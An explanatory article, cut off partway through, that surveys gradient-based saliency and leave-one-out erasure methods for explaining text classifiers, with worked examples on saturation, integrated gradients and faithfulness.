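# Saliency and Erasure Explanations for Text Classifiers

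## From image saliency maps to text

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affected a model's output, and displays the scores over the input. On a photograph of a dog, the map might highlight the dog's face; in a film review, it might shade the word "dreadful" dark red. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers and began applying it to text in about 2015, in both cases because a neural network does not show how it reached its output. They adapted two procedures, one that computes a derivative of the model's output and another that covers up part of the input and measures how much the output changes. Both were designed for photographs, and some of the things that are true of photographs are not true of sentences.

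### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Recognizing handwritten digits is the textbook example, also used in *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026). The classifier takes in 28 × 28 = 784 grey levels and returns ten probabilities, one per digit. A sentiment classifier does the same for text with two classes, positive and negative.

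Just before the probabilities, the network computes one unbounded number per class, the logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability computed from it, and the difference sometimes matters. If the logits are 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 0.88. Lowering the negative logit to −2 raises that probability to 0.98, although the positive logit is unchanged. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit when they synthesised images typical of a class. They also used it for their saliency maps.

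The derivative of a class score with respect to one input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for every input number. Training a network also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Back-propagation computes them in one pass from the output back towards the input. A saliency method keeps the weights fixed and continues this pass all the way to the input.

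### Two ways to explain a photograph

Simonyan and colleagues started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w \cdot I + b$, the size of a pixel's weight would be its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum. Close to one particular image, though, a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient at that image. So an image and a class go in, and out comes one derivative per pixel and colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and laid the results out as a picture of the same size as the photograph. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the class score a lot. The whole map costs a single backward pass. (They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique, published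 in 2010.)

The bright pixels seem to fall mostly on the object, even though the network learned from image labels alone, without outlines or boxes. Simonyan and colleagues took the brightest 5% of pixels as probable object and the dimmest 30% as probable background. Because a saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a colour-segmentation algorithm to classify the remaining pixels. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of test images in a 2013 localisation contest, while the winner, which was trained for localisation, failed on 29.9%. However, the contest measured whether the maps find objects, and a classifier could in principle base its answer on something else in the picture.

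Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier locates the object or just uses its surroundings. Their method, occlusion, requires no gradients. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the classifier again at every position, and mapped the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. Low values on the map mark regions that the classifier relied on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

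Their photograph of a car is more instructive. The lettering on the car produced the strongest response in the layer they examined, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In this example, one of three they printed, strong activity inside the network was therefore a poor guide to what the output depended on.

Occlusion measures the effect of a large change and requires one run of the classifier per position, while a gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change and covers every pixel at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, shows how much the results can differ, using the toy function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Setting the input to zero lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. The derivative at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, because the curve has flattened out by then, so a gradient map would show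 the feature as almost irrelevant.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that people who ask whether something mattered usually want to know what would happen if it were removed. A gradient approximates the effect of removal only where the model is close to linear between the original input and the input with that part removed, and ordinary training does nothing to make it so. The paper also criticizes occlusion, because a patched input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs more than the role of the hidden part.

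### Tokens and embeddings

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is to repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. Baptista and colleagues illustrate this with the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The same procedure on English yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Most common words become one token and rare words become several, so an explanation of a text classifier may assign scores to fragments of words.

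A token is identified by its position in a list. The numerical difference between two positions has no meaning, and there is nothing between token 4,016 and token 4,017. Neural networks need quantities that can vary smoothly, so the model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, an embedding has 768 numbers. After the look-up, the model does all its arithmetic on embeddings.

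Most current language models are transformers, which are built around attention, an operation that recomputes the vector at each position as a weighted mix of vectors from other positions. Sarpong and Commey consider these weights, which look like ready-made importance scores, at best a partial attribution because they show where the model attends but not why that matters for the prediction.

There are two common ways to build a text classifier from such a model. One is to add a classification layer to an encoder, a fairly small transformer that reads the whole text at once, and train it on labelled examples. The other is to prompt a large generative model to name the class. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared the two on four sentiment and topic benchmarks. Prompting was less accurate or only marginally more accurate, and it cost up to a hundred times more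 to run. Most of the older explanation studies used encoders, so they concern a kind of classifier that is still practical.

### What changes when pixels become words

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied gradient maps to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, an early and influential paper. They named two differences from vision. The basic unit of language is the word, which is represented by a whole vector rather than a single pixel, and a sequence of words has more structure than an arrangement of pixels. Their map of "I hate the movie" has a row for each word and a cell for each number in that word's embedding. The row for "hate" stands out, as one would hope. But a reader wants one score per word, so someone has to choose how to reduce each row of derivatives to a single number.

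The derivatives are harder to interpret for text than for a photograph. A pixel is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, but networks treat it as continuous, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives a darker pixel. There is no such thing as a quarter of the token "apple". In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) scale the token's embedding instead. The vector for "apple" shrinks to a quarter of its length but keeps its direction, so they argue that it still means apple, only more faintly. They tested this on a classifier that assigns DNA sequences to one of four broad groups of organisms. With tokens scaled by varying amounts, it was right 98.4% of the time, almost as often as on the untouched sequences. When they rounded every scaling factor to zero or one, accuracy fell to 76.4%. Either the tokens with shortened vectors were still supplying much of the information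 the classifier needed, or the zeroed vectors disrupted it. Neither explanation makes a shortened vector a simple counterpart of a darkened pixel.

Sanyal and Ren (2021) stress in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that the points between word embeddings generally correspond to no word. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) argue that explanations of text classifiers should therefore not rely on gradients at all, because a slightly altered embedding, unlike a slightly altered photograph, is an input that no text could produce. That conclusion seems stronger than the premise allows. The gradient is computed at the embeddings of a real sentence and correctly describes the model there. But it is not guaranteed to predict what happens when a word is replaced by another whose embedding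 is some distance away. Experiments are needed to find out how well it predicts this.

One way to make words more like pixels is to write each word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) do this in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, but point out a difference. A pixel at zero is black and can be an important part of a picture, while a zero in the list means only that the word is not some other word. They therefore keep only the derivative at the 1.

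Occlusion has a different difficulty, because text has no equivalent of the grey square that can hide part of an image. Grey is not the only choice for images, and Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image over one set to zero. Still, a photograph with a grey square on it looks like a partly hidden photograph. For text, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) lists two options, deleting the word or replacing it with a special "unknown" token. Neither guarantees that the model can interpret what remains. According to Madsen and colleagues, zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are all out-of-distribution, and a language model with ordinary training has never learned how to handle a missing word.

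Deleting a word can change a classifier's prediction simply by making the text ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a.", which it labels negative, so the word appears decisive. But deleting almost any word from a positive sentence would have the same effect, and deleting words from a negative sentence would have none. The scores would reflect syntax, though they would appear to reflect sentiment. How far real classifiers behave this way is an empirical question.

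Word order is the remaining difference, and the evidence on it is mixed. "The public loved the film the critics hated" and "The critics loved the film the public hated" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. But in *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of sentences that classifiers built on BERT (an encoder from 2018) had labelled correctly, and 75% to 90% of the labels stayed the same on five of six two-way tasks. Guessing would have preserved half the labels, so these figures somewhat overstate how little word order mattered, but the classifiers' confidence hardly dropped either. One classifier labelled "the film thrilling performances are 's" positive with the same confidence as the sentence in its proper order. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about 51%.

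Newer language models do represent word order internally. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of models arrange the same sentences in their internal vectors. The similarity fell from 0.47 to 0.44 when one model of the pair received paraphrases, and to 0.22 when it received the original words scrambled. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer but more in deeper layers. This is consistent with the shuffling result, because a classifier built on a model that represents word order can still ignore that order when a few strong words determine the label.

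How well saliency maps work for text depends on the task. Giving each token one score suits a classifier that reacts to "thrilling" wherever it appears, but works much less well for one that has combined "not" and "good" into a meaning neither word has alone. Sarpong and Commey consider this loss of composition the main difficulty specific to language.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can look at a saliency map for a photograph and see whether it picks out the object, but *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) notes that text offers no such easy check. Even for photographs, looking shows only whether the map agrees with the viewer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how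 accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output.

An explanation can be accurate about a classifier and still look wrong to a reader. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before. An explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The explanation is probably accurate, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism". A map that highlighted "God" and "church" instead would have seemed more sensible to readers but hidden the classifier's reliance on headers.

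Such a pleasing map can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also conclude that tests of faithfulness must not rely on human approval, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong about some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which tasks. In November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still described measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process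 directly. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

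## Gradient saliency for words

The weighted sum that approximates a class score close to one particular input is known as its first-order Taylor expansion. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to $e_i$. If each embedding moves a little, from $e_i$ to $e_i'$, the class score becomes approximately

$$S_c(e') \approx S_c(e) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \cdot (e_i' - e_i)$$

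The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. How to reduce each $g_i$ to one score per word depends on which change $e_i' - e_i$ the reader has in mind, and the early papers on text made different choices.

### The first maps of text

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) seem to have been the first to transfer gradient saliency to text, in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They wanted to summarise film reviews by picking out the sentences that mattered most to a sentiment classifier. Their network first turned the word embeddings of each sentence into a sentence vector, then turned the sentence vectors into a single vector for the review. Because every sentence had its own vector, they could score sentences in the same way as words.

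They ran the classifier on a review, flipped the predicted label, and computed the loss for the flipped label. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is large when the classifier assigns the given label a low probability. They then back-propagated from this loss to each embedding and took the absolute value of the dot product of the resulting gradient and the embedding.

To check the result, Denil and colleagues trained a second classifier on whole reviews. It used naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words. On the 25,000 test reviews, its accuracy was 83.0% with the full text, 82.8% with only the highest-ranked fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% with a random fifth. Using only the first and last sentences, a common shortcut for summaries, gave 68.6%. The highest-ranked sentences clearly carried most of the sentiment. But the naive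 Bayes classifier had no connection to the network, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the network relied on those sentences.

A year later, Li and colleagues differentiated the class score and kept the absolute value of every derivative. Their sentiment maps show all 60 values for each word. They averaged these values only in a later experiment, on a network they had trained to reproduce its input sentence.

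### Reducing a vector to one number

The mean absolute value is one of three common reductions. Up to a constant factor, it gives the largest change in the class score that is possible when every number in the embedding may move by the same small amount. The second is the norm, or length, of the gradient vector, which gives the largest change that a short step of fixed length can produce in any direction. The two usually behave alike, and both measure sensitivity but not whether the word supports the class or counts against it. The step that has the largest effect on the score generally leads to a point that is not the embedding of any word.

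Gradient times input, the third reduction, is the dot product $g_i \cdot e_i$. Here is an invented example with two-number embeddings, in which the class is "negative":

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Mean absolute value | Norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | (1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| movie | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| interesting | (2, 1) | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.7 |

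"Movie" matters most by the first two measures. Gradient times input gives it zero because the gradient is at right angles to the embedding, so shrinking the embedding slightly would not change the score. "Interesting" gets a negative number because it counts against the class.

There are two ways to derive this formula. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) starts from the Taylor expansion and sets one input to zero. With $e_i' = 0$, the predicted change in the class score is $-g_i \cdot e_i$, so gradient times input estimates how much the score would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the token. This approximates the effect of erasure without running the classifier again.

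The other way starts from the look-up of the embedding. Let $z$ be the token's one-hot vector, the vocabulary-long list with a single 1. If $w_v$ is the embedding of vocabulary entry $v$, then the look-up is a multiplication:

$$e = \sum_{v} z_v\, w_v$$

The chain rule gives the derivative of the class score with respect to each entry of the list:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_v} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e} \cdot \frac{\partial e}{\partial z_v} = g \cdot w_v$$

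At the token's own entry, $w_v$ is $e$, which gives $g \cdot e$. Denil and colleagues published this derivation in 2014. Ding and colleagues presented it in 2019 as a more principled alternative to the mean absolute value, and kept the sign, which Denil and colleagues had dropped. Ding and colleagues knew of no work before that of Li and colleagues that had used saliency to interpret language models. They also note that if a word occurs twice in a sentence, the program must make a separate copy of its embedding for each occurrence, or the two gradients merge.

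The entries that both papers discard can be used to roughly estimate the effect of replacing the token with another word. Subtracting the token's own entry from the other word's entry gives this estimate, $g \cdot (w_v - e)$.

### What the sign means

The sign of a gradient is often unhelpful for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball classifier, which has positive derivatives for a white ball on a dark background and negative ones for a dark ball on a bright background. The paper found that absolute values gave clearer maps of ordinary photographs, while signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. The sign is also unhelpful for a single number in a word embedding, because a higher value has no fixed meaning there. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding combines all the numbers, and it is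 positive if shrinking the embedding would lower the class score and negative if shrinking it would raise the score, so its sign separates praise from complaints in a mixed review.

Multiplying by the input also has drawbacks. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black pixel, stored as zero, can never appear on such a map, even when the object is a black ball. They also suspect that some of the maps' sharpness comes from the photograph. In text, the length of the embedding has a similar effect. If two words have gradients of equal size, each pointing in the same direction as the word's embedding, the word with the longer embedding gets the higher score.

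The score also depends on where zero lies. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that gradient times input implicitly compares the input with an all-zero reference. Their 2016 paper shows why this matters for one-hot inputs. In a network that reads DNA letters, adding the same constant to the weights of all four letters and correcting for it elsewhere changes the scores but leaves the output the same for every sequence. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average weight over the letters first. The equivalent for text would be to subtract the average of $g \cdot w_v$ over the vocabulary, which compares the word with an average word instead of a zero vector. Deriving the score from one-hot inputs thus does not remove the need to choose a reference. In machine translation, the signed score beat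 the mean absolute value on some networks and did much worse on others.

### "I hate the movie" on three networks

Li and colleagues compared saliency maps from three sentiment classifiers. All three were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector after each word. The first was a simple recurrent network. The second was an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the vector keeps and drops. The third was a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads the sentence backwards. Their accuracies in telling positive sentences from negative ones were close, at 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% respectively.

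All three maps highlight "hate" in "I hate the movie", most cleanly for the bidirectional LSTM. "Hate" still stands out in "I hate the movie that I saw last night", but the simple network's map also highlights words unrelated to sentiment. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that LSTMs succeed because they focus more sharply on the key words.

Their last example casts doubt on that reading. The simple network correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its map highlights the second clause and gives almost no saliency to "I hate the movie". When they ran the network on "though the plot is interesting" alone, it labelled the clause positive with high confidence, so the negative label for the whole sentence must have come from the first clause. The LSTM's map emphasises the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's map highlights both "hate the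 movie" and "plot is interesting".

Part of the problem may be that an absolute derivative has no sign, so the large value at "interesting" could belong to a word that counts against the answer. But the missing sign does not explain the blank at "hate". A derivative can shrink as back-propagation carries it through many steps of a recurrent network, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Li and colleagues doubted this explanation because the network had evidently used the first clause. Both can be true, because a unit at the flat end of its range can hold its value and pass it on to later steps while its derivative is close to zero. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate what a word contributes and may fail where the network is highly nonlinear. If so, a sharper map is weak evidence about which words the network used, since it may reflect better-behaved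 derivatives instead.

### Saturation

The flat end of a curve causes trouble even in a very small model. Let $x$ be 1 if a review contains "dreadful" and 0 if it does not, let $y$ do the same for "dull", and let the probability that the review is negative be

$$p = \sigma(-3 + 6x + 2y), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A review with both words has a logit of 5 and $p = 0.993$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, here 0.0066, so the derivative of $p$ with respect to $x$ is $6 \times 0.0066 = 0.040$. Since $x = 1$, gradient times input is also 0.040, which makes "dreadful" look almost irrelevant. But removing the word by setting $x$ to 0 lowers the logit to −1 and $p$ to 0.269, a drop of 0.724 that changes the label.

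In this model, explaining the logit instead of the probability solves the problem. The logit is a weighted sum, so gradient times input gives 6 for "dreadful" and 2 for "dull", exactly the amount by which the logit falls when that word is removed. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues recommended explaining the value before the sigmoid for a similar reason. When several inputs are each enough for a confident answer, they share a probability that cannot exceed 1, so each looks less important than it would alone. The flipped label that Denil and colleagues used has much the same effect. The loss for the label "positive" is $-\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $6p = 5.96$, so a confident prediction hardly weakens the signal.

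Neither trick helps when the flat stretch is inside the network. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) give the example of a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, changing either one slightly leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Setting either input to zero also leaves the output at 1, so erasing one input at a time fails too. A classifier could have the same problem with a review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "appalling".

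Gradient times input can also make the opposite error, overstating an input's effect. For example, a unit might output zero for inputs up to 10 and the excess over 10 for larger inputs. At an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1 but gradient times input is 10.1. At 9.9, both are zero.

These are toy cases, but Shrikumar and colleagues also tested a trained network for which they knew the right answer. In the 2016 paper they generated DNA sequences 200 letters long and labelled a sequence positive only if it contained both GATA and CAGATG. The network learned the task fairly well. In the example they show, gradient times input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and propagates the differences back through the network in a single pass.

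### Averaging over noise or along a path

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues designed the method to remove speckle from image maps. They changed a photograph gradually, by a total amount too small to see, and found that the derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated widely. Averaging over noisy copies smooths out these fluctuations. They recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because there was no known right answer, and they acknowledged that the speckle might accurately show how the network decides, in which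 case smoothing would remove information.

Ding and colleagues adapted SmoothGrad to text by adding noise to the embeddings. They hoped it would also help with saturation. It can, but only if the noise is large enough to reach a steeper part of the curve. In the model with "dreadful" and "dull", noise of 0.15 raises the score of "dreadful" from 0.040 to about 0.06. Noise of 0.5 raises it to about 0.25, which is still far below 0.724, and at that level many of the noisy copies barely resemble the original.

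That is a risk for photographs as well. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to noisy copies with pixel values outside the permitted range. Embeddings have no such range, so it is harder to say what 15% noise would mean. Almost every noisy embedding is also a vector that the model never received in training.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with saturation more directly. It starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of any signal, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way. For token $i$, with baseline embedding $e_i'$, the score is

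$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path crosses the steep part of the curve even if the curve is flat at the end of the path. The scores add up to the difference between the class score at the input and the class score at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the small model, $p$ rises from 0.047 to 0.993 along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. "Dreadful" gets three quarters of the increase and "dull" gets one quarter, in proportion to their weights.

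| Method, applied to $p$ | "dreadful" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| SmoothGrad times input, noise 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.709 | 0.236 |
| Fall in $p$ when only this word goes | 0.724 | 0.041 |

Integrated gradients come close to the effect of erasure for "dreadful" but are nearly six times as large for "dull". Both figures for "dull" are correct. The word adds little to a review that already contains "dreadful", but it would add 0.222 to a review that contained neither word. The integration path passes through points where both words are only partly present, and "dull" still makes a difference at those points.

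Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average over the different orders of adding the inputs, give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They also object to DeepLIFT because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list the baseline and the path among the choices that every user of such a method should report.

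Choosing a baseline for text is awkward. Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings of zeros but conceded that these, unlike a black photograph, are not a valid input. They argued that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. This empirical tendency may not hold for every model. Sanyal and Ren objected to the rest of the path because the points between embeddings do not correspond to any word.

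Still, the method can produce useful findings. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts the type of answer a question needs. The phrase "how many" counted toward a numeric answer, as it should. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the method attributed part of the "yes or no" prediction to "charles", which suggests that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

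Both repairs lose much of the speed that made gradients attractive. SmoothGrad needs about 50 backward passes instead of one, and integrated gradients need between 20 and 300, or up to 1,000 for the translation network that Sundararajan and colleagues examined. Completeness makes it possible to check integrated gradients by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference it should equal, and to add steps if they disagree. SmoothGrad has no such check. Erasing each word in turn from a 30-word sentence takes only 30 runs of the classifier, so either repair may take more computation than the erasures that gradient times input was supposed to approximate.

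### Gradients and their successors in 2026

Newer methods combine gradients with other signals. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) presents one for generative models that predict the next token. HETA scores each token by multiplying two factors. The first traces how attention carries information from the token to the position of the prediction. The second is a weighted sum of a curvature term, computed from second derivatives (the Hessian is the table of all of them), and a masking term, which measures how much blanking out the token changes the predicted probabilities. All the parts are zero or positive, so the scores don't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

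Pramanik and colleagues tested the methods against direct interventions on 2,000 examples. They replaced the signals from each method's highest-ranked tokens to the predicted position with signals from another run, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters), the rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.41 for plain token gradients and 0.78 for HETA. On the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.40 and 0.75. Plain gradients therefore carry real information about what these models rely on, but 35% of the ten tokens they ranked highest on GPT-J had almost no effect, against 12% for HETA. In deletion tests on GPT-J, the gap between HETA and integrated gradients was much smaller.

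Second derivatives are useful because they can be large where first derivatives vanish. In the small model, adding the second-order term to the Taylor expansion raises the estimated effect of removing "dreadful" from 0.040 to 0.158, still far from 0.724. In Shrikumar and colleagues' example with the capped sum, the second derivatives are also zero, because a flat stretch has no curvature.

Pramanik and colleagues offer a similar example against integrated gradients. The output is zero until the sum of two inputs exceeds 2, the baseline is $(-1,-1)$ and the input is $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients give zero to both inputs, although a large enough first input would raise the output. This objection seems weak. The output is zero at both ends of the path, so there is no change to divide between the inputs, and the second derivatives at $(0,0)$ are also zero.

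HETA's masking term does not depend on derivatives, which may explain part of its advantage in tests that remove or replace information. Ablation results are mixed on this point. On a measure of faithfulness error, masking alone did better than curvature alone (0.179 against 0.254), and equal weights did best (0.108). On a measure of how far the output shifts when the input is perturbed according to the scores, curvature alone did slightly better than masking alone (2.89 against 2.23), and the full method did far better than either (9.78). The full method took 455 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens. A version using squared gradients instead of second derivatives took 240 seconds but did worse on deletion tests.

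## Erasing one word at a time

Gradient times input estimates how far a class score would fall if a token were removed. Leave-one-out erasure measures the fall directly by running the classifier again on the text without that token. It is the closest text equivalent of sliding a grey square across a photograph to see how an image classifier's score changes.

### The procedure and its cost

Let $x$ be a text of $n$ tokens and $c$ the class that the classifier predicts for it.

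1. Run the classifier on the full text and record the probability $P(c \mid x)$.
2. For each position $i$ from 1 to $n$, make a copy $x_{-i}$ of the text without token $i$, run the classifier on the copy and record $P(c \mid x_{-i})$.
3. Give token $i$ the score $P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x_{-i})$.

Suppose a classifier gives "a slow but charming film" a 0.80 probability of being positive. A word's score is how much that probability drops when the word is erased. If the probability is 0.25 without "charming" and 0.93 without "slow", then "charming" scores 0.55 and "slow" scores −0.13. The sign shows whether the word supported the class or counted against it. Scoring every token in a text of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs of the classifier, so this example takes six.

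The procedure needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* because many companies reach their models through an interface that returns only outputs, so they cannot compute gradients. The procedure also works on classifiers that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

Erasing one word at a time takes much more computing time for long texts, because a longer text needs more runs and each run takes longer. A 30-token sentence needs 31 runs, while a 5,000-token report needs 5,001, in which the classifier processes about 25 million tokens in total. The runs are independent, so a computer can do many of them in parallel. Zhang and colleagues consider the method suitable for checks before deployment and for occasional audits, but possibly too computationally demanding to run on every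 prediction.

For long texts, far fewer runs may be enough. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fade out each token with a weight that goes from 0 (fully present) to 1 (gone). They write the output as a Taylor series in these weights around the full text. Back-propagation gives all the first-order terms exactly. They estimate the higher-order terms from derivatives of the gradient in random directions, and for the tokens with the least certain estimates, they erase the token and run the model.

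Their guarantee rests on an assumption they call stability, which means roughly that the higher-order terms shrink quickly however long the text is. If it holds, then with 99% probability all $n$ results have an error of at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, and the number of runs is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The length of the text does not appear in this expression. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. If we ignore that factor, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires about 215 runs, so the method would save no runs on a sentence but many on a long report. It needs access to the model's internals, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and found that the terms shrank as the assumption requires,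 though larger models may behave differently.

### Two precursors

The idea was applied to tabular data before text. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko explained a classifier's predictions by comparing each one with the prediction the classifier would make if the value of one feature were unknown. To simulate the missing value, they averaged the predictions over the values the feature could take. They proposed comparing the two predictions by their difference in probabilities, log-probabilities or log-odds.

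Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, left out words one at a time but compared sentence vectors instead of outputs. If $h(S)$ is the vector that a network computes for a sentence $S$, and $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, their omission score is

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h(S),\, h(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

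The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a word scores zero if removing it leaves the vector's direction unchanged. Kádár and colleagues studied a network with two branches that share word embeddings. One branch predicts a picture from its caption, and the other predicts the next word. In one caption, "pizza" had the highest score in the picture branch. That branch retrieved a photograph of a pizza on a plate for the full caption, and a photograph of a table with salad-like dishes when "pizza" was removed.

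The picture branch had high scores mainly for nouns, lower ones for adjectives and low ones for verbs and function words. Scores in the next-word branch were more even, with relatively more weight on prepositions and determiners. A word's importance therefore depends on the task, even when the sentence and the embeddings are the same. However, an omission score has no sign, and a sentence vector can change without affecting the output.

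### The formula of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, made erasure a general method for language networks. They criticised gradient maps, the subject of a 2015 paper on which Jiwei Li was also first author, for assuming that the class score is a linear combination of the input features. They erased words, single dimensions of the word embeddings and single units inside the network. They also used reinforcement learning to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label.

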